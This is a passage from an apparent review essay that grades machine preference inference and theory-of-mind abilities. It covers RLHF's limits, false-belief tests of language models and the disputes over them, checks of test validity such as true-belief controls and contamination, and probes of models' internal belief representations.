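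There is also a technical objection, which is that the chatbot can learn the majority's preference rather than the user's. Suppose 60% of the people making comparisons prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones. The reward model will score short answers higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and a chatbot that maximizes the score will give everyone short answers unless something in the conversation suggests otherwise. Laidlaw and colleagues add that people can be fooled into approving unhelpful answers, and that judging one reply at a time discourages a chatbot from asking clarifying questions. They propose assistance games as a replacement but did not compare AssistanceZero with full RLHF, because people would struggle to judge single moves in Minecraft.

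It seems fair to count RLHF as evidence that machines can learn preferences from human judgments and act on them, but only as weak evidence about whether they can work out what a particular stranger wants. It provides almost no evidence about cooperation between parties with separate interests. The agenda also deserves little credit for RLHF, which was already in use when the agenda came out.

### Agents with a reason to mislead

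People often have reasons to hide what they want. Suppose a keen buyer looks at a used piano and shrugs. The seller thinks keen and casual buyers are equally common, and that a casual buyer shrugs 80% of the time and a keen one 20%. After the shrug, the seller thinks there is an 80% chance that this buyer is casual. But if keen buyers know that enthusiasm raises the price, they may shrug just as often as casual ones, and then the seller learns nothing from the shrug. The seller has to reason about what the buyer expects the seller to infer, which is a problem of recursive beliefs.

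The main experiments on preference inference leave out the problem of agents that have a reason to mislead whoever is observing them. The agents that ToMnet observed had no stake in its predictions. In an assistance game, the person and the machine share a reward, so neither gains by misleading the other. Skalse and Abate's theory covers a single agent, and they leave settings with several agents to future work.

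*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) comes closer because it covers agents that respond to each other. It shows that the agents' exact rewards can be impossible to identify from one fixed pair of policies, so its goal is an estimate that roughly preserves their strategic behavior. That may be enough for cooperation, since Row, in the agenda's game, needed to know only that Column would pick C, not how much Column enjoyed it. But one of the paper's main settings assumes that the responding agent follows its real rewards, apart from some randomness. An agent that acts against its immediate interests to look indifferent would break that assumption.

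A group can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the rules. For example, in a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidders who know what the item is worth to them do best by bidding that amount. The auction rewards honesty, so the auctioneer doesn't have to understand the bidders. This solution would fall under institutions in the agenda.

### The grade for preferences

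| Test | Mark | Main evidence | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction | Partly met | ToMnet (2018), AssistanceZero (2025) | Preferences that people can't fully state |
| Generalization | Partly met | AssistanceZero (2025) | New kinds of task, and people with unusual tastes |
| Use in action | Partly met | AssistanceZero (2025), RLHF | Success with individuals in several settings |
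| Joint benefit | Partly met | AssistanceZero (2025) | Partners with separate interests |

The mark for prediction is debatable. Two groups have built systems that infer goals in quite different settings, and someone who counts a favorite object or a blueprint as a preference could raise the mark to "met". It is lower here because the researchers supplied so much, including the set of possible goals and training data in which the goals were known.

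AssistanceZero made building easier for real people, a kind of benefit that most of the experiments on predicting behavior did not show. But it did so in a game of pure common interest, so the mark for joint benefit stays at "partly met". The marks do not cover how well chatbots infer an individual user's tastes from conversation. Good results there, with unusual users and vague requests, could raise the marks for prediction and generalization.

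## Scoring belief reasoning: what false-belief tests of language models found

The scores for recursive beliefs have so far come from games, in which each agent was trained for a single task. Unlike Hanabi agents, language models can read a short story and try to answer questions about what each character believes. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) covered 58 papers and found that most of this research uses false-belief tests and that OpenAI's GPT models dominate it.

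Researchers mainly use two kinds of story. Unexpected-transfer stories follow the pattern of the Sally–Anne test. In unexpected-contents stories, a character reads a misleading label on a closed container. In both, the model has to predict what the character believes or will do next.

### From failure to 93% correct

In *Neural Theory-of-Mind* (2022), Maarten Sap and colleagues tested GPT-3 on two existing sets of questions, one about people's motives and reactions in everyday situations and another, ToMi, based on stories modeled on the Sally–Anne test. GPT-3 got 55% of the first set and 60% of the second right, well below human scores. They concluded that theory of mind does not emerge automatically in large language models.

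In February 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski released a preprint called *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*. He reported that a version of GPT-3.5 answered 93% of false-belief tasks correctly, and compared this to the performance of a nine-year-old child. Nobody had trained the model for such tasks, so he suggested that the ability was a by-product of learning to predict text.

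Ullman (2023), a psychologist at Harvard, replied the same month with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, which made small changes to the kind of story Kosinski had used. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe one of these changes in *Understanding Large Language Models*. In the original story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should believe it contains chocolate, and GPT-3.5 answered correctly. Ullman then made the bag transparent. The character can now see the popcorn and has no false belief, but GPT-3.5 still predicted that she would believe the label.

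Making the bag transparent helps distinguish between two ways of getting the original story right. A model that works out what the character can see will change its answer, while one that has learned to pick the label whenever it doesn't match the contents will still pick the label. Ullman argued that such failures should outweigh a high average score. This is strict, since people also make occasional mistakes, but reasonable when a model reliably gets a whole type of story wrong.

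Natalie Shapira and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in May 2023 in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unintended cues.) On six tasks, the models showed some ability to reason about mental states but did much worse on examples designed to defeat shortcuts.

It is less clear what exactly the models were missing. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-container story one step at a time and found that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container also recognizes what is in it. According to Keller and Eisenmann, stating this outright corrected many of the errors. The models may therefore have been able to reason about beliefs but not about what people can see. Either weakness produces a wrong prediction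 about the character and lowers the models' scores, but a gap in common sense may be easier to fix.

### Kosinski's second version

Kosinski published a different version of his study in November 2024, as *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks, so that models could not have memorized them. Each task had eight scenarios: one with a false belief, three similar ones in which the character's belief was true, and reversed versions of all four. A model solved a task only if it got all eight right. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as a six-year-old. The version of GPT-3.5 that had scored 93% in the preprint solved 20%.

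Stricter scoring explains part of that drop. A model that gets each scenario right 93% of the time, with independent errors, would get all eight right about 56% of the time (0.93⁸). The actual figure was 20%, which suggests that the true-belief scenarios also exposed a real weakness. By the same rough calculation, GPT-4 would need to get about 96% of single scenarios right to solve 75% of the tasks.

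Later surveys have not always distinguished between the versions. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) gives the preprint's score of 93% and its comparison with nine-year-olds. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* cites the 2024 version and describes Ullman's 2023 criticism as coming after it. Ullman was responding to the preprint, whose tasks lacked the strict scoring of the 2024 version, so his paper is good evidence against the 93% score but doesn't refute the later score of 75%.

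### Tests built in response to the dispute

Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023), in *FANTOM*, replaced stories with conversations. Authors of stories tend to include hints, such as a sentence saying that Carlos did not see the apple move, and a model can use these without working out who knows what. In one of the conversations in FANToM, Kailey leaves to get coffee, and while she is away, Linda tells the others that her dog is a golden retriever. The model reads the whole conversation. It then has to answer several kinds of question:

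- What breed would Kailey think the dog is?
- Who knows the correct answer to the question about the breed?
- Who knows that Linda has a golden retriever?

The questions include free-text, list and yes-or-no formats, but the answers all depend on who was present. Kim and colleagues call a model's theory of mind "illusory" if it gets some of these questions right and others wrong. Their strict score gives credit only if the model correctly answers every kind of question about the same piece of information. It leaves out free-text answers so that models can be compared with humans. GPT-4, the best of the 13 models they tested, scored 12.3%, while graduate students scored 87.5%. Asking the models to reason step by step helped most of them, but they still scored far below the students.

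The human score comes from only 32 sets of questions, so each set is worth about three points. The students also didn't have to answer the yes-or-no questions, because their lists of who knew the information already gave the answers. Models had to answer both formats and could contradict themselves, so the comparison somewhat favors the students.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) wrote the 2,860 multiple-choice questions in *ToMBench* from scratch so that models would not have seen them in training. The questions cover eight tasks and 31 abilities, extending beyond beliefs to hidden emotions, hints and white lies. GPT-4 averaged 75.3% across the tasks, compared with 85.4% for 20 graduate students, but it did better than the students on the false-belief questions. Chen, Wu and colleagues attribute this to the predictable form of such stories, in which someone moves an object while someone else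 is away, and to the many examples models have seen. A model can therefore recognize a familiar plot even in newly worded questions, where it can't recite a memorized answer.

### Human-level scores in 2024

Two other studies from 2024 were more favorable to GPT-4. James Strachan and colleagues gave several models and 1,907 people a set of tests from psychology. GPT-4 matched or exceeded human performance on false beliefs, indirect requests and irony. It did worse at recognizing a faux pas, such as an unintentionally hurtful remark. Further tests suggested that GPT-4 could work out what the speaker didn't know but tended not to commit to a conclusion. The main objection to these results, which Keller and Eisenmann report, is that many of the tests were already public and were probably in GPT-4's training data.

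Winnie Street and colleagues tested language models on recursive beliefs up to the sixth order. Sally's belief about her marble is first-order, and a belief about Sally's belief is second-order. GPT-4 performed at an adult level overall and beat adults on the sixth-order questions. But a 2023 study by Max van Duijn and colleagues found that large models such as GPT-4 passed the original second-order Sally–Anne test but did not always pass reformulated versions.

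GPT-4 scored at or above the human level on short false-belief stories and far below it on FANToM. These results are compatible because a short story usually involves one change and one question, while FANToM's strict score requires consistent answers about who heard what in a conversation that several people join and leave.

### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and its developers use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to make those steps more useful. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, January 2026) reported how GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini did on the tests that van Duijn had used in 2023. All of them got every first-order Sally–Anne question right, and only Grok 3 mini missed a second-order one. GPT-5 also correctly answered and explained all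 the "strange stories", which involve lies, sarcasm and bluffing.

de Haan and colleagues then wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations, because his originals had been public for years. In one of them, Jake puts toys in a shoebox, closes it and writes a label on it. He then reads the label, which says "nike shoes". Claude with its reasoning switched off answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes, but corrected itself when asked why. With reasoning switched on, Claude got full marks on this story. Over all 14 questions, it earned 71% of the available points with reasoning and 50% without. The model seems to have had the ability already and to have used it more reliably when it reasoned first.

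All the models failed the same two altered stories. In one, Adu puts a flower in a transparent bag and leaves the room. Lin moves the flower to an aquarium and also leaves. When Adu comes back, he can presumably see the flower in the aquarium, but most of the models predicted that he would look in the bag. In the other story, Lin moves the flower from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase, where it is equally visible. Claude's reasoning described this story as a classic false-belief task.

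de Haan and colleagues suggest that these stories are hard because the reader has to picture the room. The wording may also be partly to blame. Each story says that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, and a human reader could take this as a hint that he still has his old belief. Testing people on the same stories would show how much of the failure is peculiar to machines.

A second weakness appears when tests include true beliefs. The next table gives results that de Haan and colleagues took from an earlier study of slightly older models. The first two score columns come from a reworded version of ToMi, and the last gives the strict score on FANToM.

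| Model | False-belief questions | True-belief questions | FANToM, all questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | 38.5% | 80.5% | 11.1% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 36% | 44.4% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77% | 59.5% | 37.9% |

A model that always assumed the character had missed the change would score 100% on false-belief questions and 0% on true-belief questions. o3-mini came fairly close to this. Its false-belief score was 61 points higher than GPT-4o's, but its average across both kinds of question was only 4.5 points higher. A study that reported only the false-belief score would have made o3-mini look almost perfect. o1-preview had a similar bias, but its FANToM score suggests that it was also better at keeping track of who knew what.

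### Failures that persist in 2026

Language models have closed much of their gap with humans on FANToM. In an informal 2026 rerun on 174 of its 870 question sets, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all got more than 60% on the strict score. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 67.4%, closing almost three-quarters of the gap between GPT-4's 2023 score and the human score. The new figures aren't fully comparable with the original ones, because the rerun used a sample and a language model did the grading.

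The models did better when they could choose between two possible beliefs than when they had to list everyone who knew something. Claude Opus 4.8 assumed that a man who joined a conversation late knew about a story told earlier. GPT-5.5 made the opposite mistake, leaving out someone who had clearly been listening because there was no explicit statement that he had learned anything. This resembles GPT-4's excessive caution about faux pas in 2024. Some errors also came from the test. In one conversation, a character greets Nina as Elena, so the model had good reason to think that he had confused the two and expected Nina to know what Elena knew. The official answer treats this as wrong.

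Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026), in *OmniToM*, looked more closely at how models track characters' beliefs. Suppose Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly answer that Bob will look in the box but wrongly say that Bob thinks Alice believes the ball is in the basket. To catch such errors, *OmniToM* has models list the facts of each story and the relevant beliefs of every character. The 895 stories come from ToMBench and have about 25 such facts and beliefs each.

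The F1 score combines the share of the model's statements that match the reference list with the share of the reference list that the model found. If a model lists 25 statements, the reference list also has 25, and 15 match, the model scores 60%. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 61.6%. Models were better at extracting plain facts than at identifying which characters believed them. When given a list of beliefs to label as private, shared or public, they were right only 56–75% of the time.

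The total scores deserve less weight than that pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, although it had scored only 73% against lists written by people. GPT-5 decided which statements matched, and when Bawatneh and colleagues replaced it with another model, scores rose by 14–19 points. The difficulty with knowing who has what information is more convincing because it also appears in FANToM. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) discusses further evidence from a method that first reduces a story to the events a character knows about. Models that did this step perfectly could nearly solve tests such as ToMi.

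Models also have difficulty recovering what someone believed before changing their mind. *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, March 2026) tested six models on conversations in which people change their minds. In one example, Alex wants to book a restaurant table for the same day and then learns that the restaurant requires 24 hours' notice. The models were right 63.9% of the time about a character's current belief but only 27.7% of the time about the belief it replaced, where guessing would have scored 25%. The best model for earlier beliefs, Llama 3.3 70B, reached 40.9%. Recovering earlier beliefs matters for cooperation because someone's past actions often make sense only in light of what they believed then. But all six models were small or well behind the best of 2026, so the result can't show that current frontier models have the same problem.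 Nguyen and colleagues had also not yet compared the models with people.

### Beliefs about an opponent

In story questions, the model reads about other agents but doesn't interact with them. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, August 2026) reported results from two games in which the model had to respond to an opponent. In one, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The other is rock-paper-scissors, with neutral letters instead of the usual names, played against programs that reason at three different depths. For example, if a player has been choosing rock often, an opponent that tracks this will choose paper, so the player should switch to scissors, unless the opponent expects that too.

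GPT-5 did about as well as people in the inspection game and better than them in rock-paper-scissors, where it adjusted its depth of reasoning to each opponent. The Hanabi agents lacked this flexibility. However, the test conditions favored the models, because people had three or four seconds to choose and had to remember earlier rounds, while the models had no such deadline and received a written history of choices.

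Some of the other models earned much more when Sohail and colleagues told them to predict the employer's next choice before making their own. GPT-4.1's average payoff rose from 18.5 to 27.8, and its predictions were better than chance. Gemini 2.0 Flash's payoff also rose, from 14.2 to 22.4, but its predictions were worse than chance. A higher payoff in this game therefore does not show that a model has predicted its opponent correctly.

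### Were the results quickly disputed?

A common charge against this research is that critics quickly disputed the results. The table compares the dates, using the month of first release for preprints and benchmarks.

| Claim | Date | First published challenge | Time between | Status in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theory of mind does not emerge automatically (*Neural Theory-of-Mind*) | October 2022 | Kosinski's preprint, February 2023 | 4 months | Outdated for simple false-belief stories |
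| GPT-3.5 gets 93% on false-belief tasks, like a nine-year-old (Kosinski's preprint) | February 2023 | Ullman, February 2023 | Less than a month | Refuted as evidence of a robust ability |
| Small alterations defeat the models (Ullman) | February 2023 | Pi and colleagues, June 2024, on the cause | 16 months | Newer models pass most alterations but not all |
| Models are far worse than people at tracking who knows what (Kim and colleagues) | October 2023 | Informal rerun, 2026 | Over 2 years | Gap much smaller; test still in use |
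| GPT-4 is 10 points behind people (Chen, Wu and colleagues) | February 2024 | Chen, Jiang and colleagues, April 2025, on multiple-choice answers | 14 months | Score outdated; stories still in use |
| GPT-4 matches or beats people on several tests (Strachan and colleagues) | May 2024 | Chen, Wu and colleagues, February 2024, on tests already public | Objection came first | Disputed for GPT-4 |
| GPT-4 handles higher-order beliefs like an adult (Street and colleagues) | May 2024 | No direct challenge known | – | Stands for the stories used |
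| GPT-4 solves 75% of stricter tasks (Kosinski's second version) | November 2024 | No direct challenge known | – | Stands for the tasks used |

The charge that results were quickly disputed is accurate for Kosinski's preprint, which drew a published reply within weeks, but it fits the benchmarks poorly. The listed challenges to ToMBench and FANToM came more than a year after those benchmarks appeared, although there may have been earlier objections. The early skeptical claims also had problems, so how quickly a result was disputed doesn't show which side was right.

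The charge also treats claims and tests as the same thing. Kosinski's preprint made a claim about GPT-3.5, and Ullman's alterations refuted the idea that the model's score showed a robust understanding of beliefs. The standard Sally–Anne test is instead saturated, meaning that models now score too high for it to distinguish between them. BigToM, a set of stories from 2023, is nearly saturated too, with 14 models scoring between 94% and 99% in the results that de Haan and colleagues collected. Saturation doesn't make a test's old results false, and the test may once have measured something real. FANToM still separates models from people, and Bawatneh and colleagues built a harder test from ToMBench's stories.

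### The provisional grade for beliefs

These marks cover first-order and recursive beliefs in text. They are provisional because researchers still disagree about whether such questions measure theory of mind.

| Test | Mark | Main evidence, with year of report | What keeps the mark down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction | Partly met | GPT-4 on Kosinski's stricter tasks (2024), GPT-5 on Sally–Anne and strange stories (2026), GPT-5.5 on FANToM (2026) | Errors about true beliefs and about who has heard what |
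| Generalization | Partly met | GPT-5 and Claude on new versions of Ullman's alterations (2026), GPT-5 against varied opponents (2026) | Two alterations that no model solved, and inconsistent answers across question formats |

I marked prediction "partly met", though it is close to "met". Several groups have found that models can infer false beliefs in newly written stories, and Kosinski's true-belief scenarios make it hard to explain GPT-4's score by a habit of always choosing the outdated answer. But reasoning models showed that habit on ToMi, and GPT-5.5 still failed about a third of the FANToM sets on the strict score. I would raise the mark if a current model did well on both true and false beliefs and didn't contradict itself when the format changed.

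The evidence that models generalize has improved a good deal since 2023. Reasoning models now pass most of the altered tests that GPT-3.5 failed, even with new wording. But a model that expects Adu to overlook a flower in plain sight is still relying too much on a familiar plot, and a partner acting on that prediction would be wrong about something most people would notice at once.

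## Checking whether a theory-of-mind test measures what it claims

A language model can answer correctly by following a familiar plot instead of the facts of a story, and a score alone doesn't show how often that happens. Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure. Six checks help establish this for tests of belief reasoning. The order matters because a test can pass the early checks and still fail a later one.

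### 1. Add true-belief controls

Suppose a test consists of 100 stories like Sally and Anne's. The right answer is always the marble's original location, so a program that always gives that location scores 100% without tracking what Sally knows. If the test adds 100 matching stories in which Sally watches the move, the program gets all of them wrong and its score drops to 50%. If the test gives credit only when both answers in a pair are right, the program scores zero.

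| Rule | False-belief stories only | All 200 stories | Correct pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always answer the original location | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Always answer the current location | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Guess between the two | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Go by what Sally saw | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Some real models come close to the second rule. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) report paired scores on BigToM, where each question has two possible answers. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted what a character would do in 97% of the true-belief stories and 19% of the false-belief ones. Its average of 58% suggests a little skill, but it got only 17% of the pairs right, which is worse than guessing. GPT-4 got 79%. GPT-3.5 mostly answered according to the facts, whereas o3-mini showed the opposite pattern on ToMi.

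Controls are also useful in tests of other abilities. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Meta's LLaMA2 beat people at recognizing a faux pas. Strachan and colleagues then varied how likely the characters were to hold the relevant belief, and concluded that LLaMA2's lead was illusory and may have come from a tendency to assume that people don't know things.

Reversing the locations in a story tests for a different shortcut. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model may answer that Anne will look in the kitchen only because forks are usually kept there. If the fork starts in the bedroom and Sally moves it to the kitchen, that association leads to the wrong answer.

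### 2. Change the wording and the setting

A model could still pass the paired test by spotting words. If every false-belief story says "while Sally is away" and every true-belief story says "Sally watches", the model can tell them apart by those phrases alone. To check for this, testers can reword a story without changing the correct answer, or they can change a fact that does change it, as Ullman did with his transparent bag. A model fails if its answer changes when only the wording has changed, or stays the same when the correct answer is different.

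Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) respond to Kosinski's 2024 study in the letter *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* They argue that researchers need tasks with radically different patterns from those in the published literature, not just new names and objects.

But altered stories can also give misleading results. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, discuss a story from Shapira's tests in which a hard drive contains audio files but its label "confusingly" says "video files". An engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label. The word "confusingly" suggests that someone is about to be confused, so a model that predicts a mistake may be responding to the narrator's hint. Ullman co-wrote this criticism after helping to popularize the method. In an experiment by Strachan and colleagues, people also did worse on altered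 stories, although models did worse still.

Hu, Sosa and Ullman recommend that testers list a question's auxiliary demands, meaning the other abilities it requires, and add controls for them. For the transparent bag, a control might ask what someone can see through clear plastic. If the model gets that wrong, its error about the character is weak evidence about its grasp of beliefs. Keeping track of events in a story is another auxiliary demand, and The Decoder reports that models had even more trouble with it than with theory of mind itself on Meta's ExploreToM test.

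### 3. Look for contamination

A test is contaminated if its items were in the model's training data. *XToM* (2025) tests models in several languages, and *MuSeToM* (2026) tests whether they can follow characters who revise their beliefs after seeing, hearing or smelling something. Both use the same two checks for contamination. The tester asks the model to produce an example from a named benchmark, or gives it the first sentence of a published story and asks for the next one. A model that reproduces the original has probably memorized it. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* describes another method, in which the tester reorders a text and measures how the probabilities the model assigns to it change. A model that has memorized the text should favor the original order.

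A contamination check that finds nothing is only mildly reassuring, since a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it. *MuSeToM* found no direct contamination in the stories it sampled, but does not rule it out.

Newly written stories help, but perhaps not for long. Hu, Sosa and Ullman warn of "training away", in which a company keeps updating a model on the questions that testers submit. They compare it to a multiplication program that only looks up answers in a table. Whenever it fails, someone adds the right answer, so it gets more questions right without learning to multiply. They recommend testing openly available models that don't change. That would exclude most of the strongest models of 2026, so testers may prefer to keep their questions secret. Street and colleagues have not released theirs, but outsiders therefore can't check them for shortcuts.

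Pang and colleagues suspect that developers trained newer models specifically on theory-of-mind tasks. They say such training would lead a model to infer false beliefs where there are none, as with the transparent container. o3-mini's scores on ToMi fit this pattern, but the gap in common sense that Pi and colleagues found could also produce these errors.

### 4. Try to pass with shortcuts

Test items can contain patterns that people don't notice but programs can use to find the answer. For instance, the correct option might usually share more words with the question than the wrong one. *Machine Theory of Mind Needs Machine Validation* (Soubki and Rambow, 2025) uses the term "machine validation" for any check that a high score doesn't come from such patterns. One check is to train a small, old language model on part of the test and score it on the rest. Nobody expects such a model to understand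 minds, so a very high score suggests that the items contain these patterns or are easy.

Soubki and Rambow tried this with three small models, including GPT-2 from 2019, and averaged their results.

| Test | Accuracy of the small models |
| --- | --- |
| SimpleToM | 97–100% |
| BigToM | 93–97% |
| FANToM, yes-or-no questions | 66% |
| Common-ToM | 61% |
| FANToM, multiple choice | 49% |

All of these questions have two possible answers, so random guessing would get about half of them right. The small models did little better than that on FANToM and Common-ToM, but scored almost perfectly on the other two.

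In a survey of 16 studies of theory of mind in language models, almost all the researchers had checked for problems that a person could spot, but fewer than half had checked for patterns that only a machine would exploit. All the researchers who reported that models outperformed humans on any part of their test had skipped the second check.

The survey gives a good reason to distrust superhuman scores, but its sample is small and some entries are debatable. Four of the 16 studies had no human scores, so Soubki and Rambow guessed whether models had beaten people. They also count ToMBench as a test on which no model beat people, although GPT-4 outscored the students on its false-belief questions. The models in the survey date from 2025 or earlier, so a newer one might exceed humans even on a validated test.

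If small models can solve a test through a shortcut, that doesn't show that a large model took the same one. The small models had been trained on thousands of similar items, while the large ones usually answered without such training. The small-model check is also separate from the contamination check. The sampled stories that came out clean in the *MuSeToM* checks were from BigToM and OpenToM, yet small models nearly solved BigToM.

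### 5. Test people too

The best large model in Soubki and Rambow's survey scored 84.5% on BigToM without practice, close to the human score of 86%. Testers who assume that people would score 100% will blame the model for errors caused by badly written questions.

When a test compares a model with people, both need to answer the same questions under similar conditions, which didn't happen on FANToM or in Sohail's games. It also matters which people are tested, because a model can match six-year-olds and still be poor at inferring what adults think.

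### 6. Compare answers to related questions

A model can give the right answer about a character's belief by misreading the story. For example, it might answer that Sam expects chocolate in the bag only because it misread the story as saying that the bag contains chocolate. Kosinski therefore asked two questions about each scenario, one about what was really in the bag and the other about what Sam believed. Each task had eight scenarios, so a model had to answer all 16 questions correctly to solve it. Contradictory answers are the sign of failure, as when a model says that Kailey missed the conversation about the dog and then lists her among those who know its breed.

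Even a test that passes all six checks may make it obvious that the question is about beliefs. *Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) divides theory of mind into two steps: deciding whether and how deeply to think about someone's mind, and then reasoning correctly about it. Wagner and colleagues had models read questions from FANToM and another test, HiToM, and say how many levels of belief each one involved. GPT-4o was almost always right, even though both tests were hard for models. They conclude that such tests mainly measure the second step. In ordinary life, people also have to take the first step without being prompted, for example by noticing that a colleague's odd request may come from a false belief.

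### Behavior or computation

Researchers who agree on all these checks may still disagree about what a good score means. Hu, Sosa and Ullman separate two questions: whether a model attributes the same beliefs and goals as people do when it sees the same behavior, and whether it does so by the same computation. They think the dispute over language models comes largely from confusing the two. Most favorable studies show that models give the same answers as people, while most critical ones use altered stories as evidence that models reach their answers differently, so both sides can be right.

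Their example is a robot programmed to touch its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. It would pass the mirror test, in which a child or an animal shows that it recognizes its reflection by reaching for a mark on its own head. Passing wouldn't show that the robot recognizes itself, nor would it make the test useless for children.

Hu, Sosa and Ullman think tests should focus on computation, because theory of mind affects too many kinds of behavior to test them all. A good account of the computation would predict how a system behaves in situations nobody has tried. But psychologists don't agree on which computation people use. People may work backward from actions to the beliefs and desires that best explain them, imagine what they would do themselves, or respond directly to visible cues.

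Pang and colleagues similarly want researchers to rule out simpler explanations, such as learned associations, before crediting a model with theory of mind, as researchers on animal behavior try to do. They don't deny that models could have it. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) argue that dismissing language models as "just next-token predictors" needs more justification. This limited point seems right, because we can know that a model was trained to predict text without knowing what it learned in order to do so.

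### Testing for a causal model

Researchers can test for an underlying theory of mind without requiring it to be a human one. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, looked for a causal model, meaning a single set of principles about how beliefs and desires lead to actions.

In the ContainerWorld test, Jason stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has beliefs about the contents, and he may dislike one of the fruits. GPT-4o had to predict which container he would open in 27 cases, which combine nine sets of beliefs with three sets of preferences. Walking to the basket makes sense only if Jason thinks the box holds only the fruit he dislikes and the basket holds some of the fruit he likes. That happens in four cases, so a program that always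 answers "box" is right 85% of the time. GPT-4o did better than that, and its predictions agreed most closely with a rule-based model that took account of beliefs, desires and effort.

Muchovej and colleagues then set the same problem at a film festival. Jason can see a film that starts in 5 minutes or one that starts in 90, and the films are action, romance or both. Each case in this MovieWorld corresponds to one in ContainerWorld, so a system that applies general principles should give matching answers. The correlation between GPT-4o's predictions in the two worlds was only 0.48, where 1 is a perfect match. When GPT-4o inferred Jason's mental states from his actions, the correlation was 0.78 for beliefs but 0.18 for desires.

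GPT-4o's predictions and explanations also weren't very consistent with each other. Suppose that, given that Jason walked to the basket, GPT-4o infers that he dislikes oranges and thinks the box holds only oranges. Given that dislike and belief, it should then predict that he will walk to the basket. A model can pass this check with an unusual theory of how people act, as long as it uses the same theory to predict and explain, but GPT-4o fell short of the near-perfect consistency that Muchovej and colleagues expected.

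The experiment is well designed, but it has gaps that the audit would reveal. Muchovej and colleagues chose not to use human answers as the standard, so they don't show how consistent people would be. A person might reasonably mind an 85-minute wait more than a 50-step walk and give different answers in the two worlds. Because "box" is right in most cases, small fluctuations in GPT-4o's confidence could also lower the correlation. They tested only GPT-4o, in November 2024, so the title's claim applies to only one old model. They expect other language models to perform similarly, but that remains to be shown, especially for reasoning models.

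### Belief representations inside models

Researchers can also study the computation by looking inside the model, as Zhu and colleagues did with Mistral-7B, a small open model. In one of their stories, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, a coworker replaces it with almond milk, and Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The researchers gave the model the story together with a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk", and recorded the activity of its attention heads, the components that pass information between words. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from this activity whether the statement was true and whether Noor believed it.

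Many attention heads indicated whether the statement was true. Most heads indicated what Noor believed no better than chance, but a group in the middle of the network did so with over 80% accuracy.

A probe can find information that a model never uses, so the researchers also shifted the activity of the best heads in the direction that represented "Noor believes this, but it is false." They then asked the model about her beliefs. They did the same with another small model, DeepSeek-7B.

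| Model | True-belief stories | False-belief stories | Correct pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, random push | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral-7B, belief push | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, belief push | 63% | 74% | 38% |

The random push made almost no difference, so the direction of the push matters. Mistral-7B still improved under paired scoring. DeepSeek-7B got many more false-belief stories right, but its pair score barely changed, which suggests that the push mostly made it more likely to assume false beliefs. The stories came from BigToM, which small models can nearly solve. The stories also state outright whether Noor sees the swap, so the results don't show that Mistral-7B can work out what a character has seen.

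Later studies describe how models track beliefs. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) used simple stories in which two characters each change one of two objects, possibly without the other's knowledge. They found that the model keeps a kind of reference to each piece of information and looks it up when a question requires it. To answer a question about a character's belief, the model first finds the reference for the right object's state and then retrieves the word for that state. If one character can see the other, a further lookup adds what the observer has learned. Natalie Shapira had also led the skeptical *Clever Hans* study, so the research includes work by a skeptic. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) proposes that models store beliefs and facts in the same internal slot and keep them apart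 by how they route information to it. Beliefs about beliefs appear to reuse that slot.

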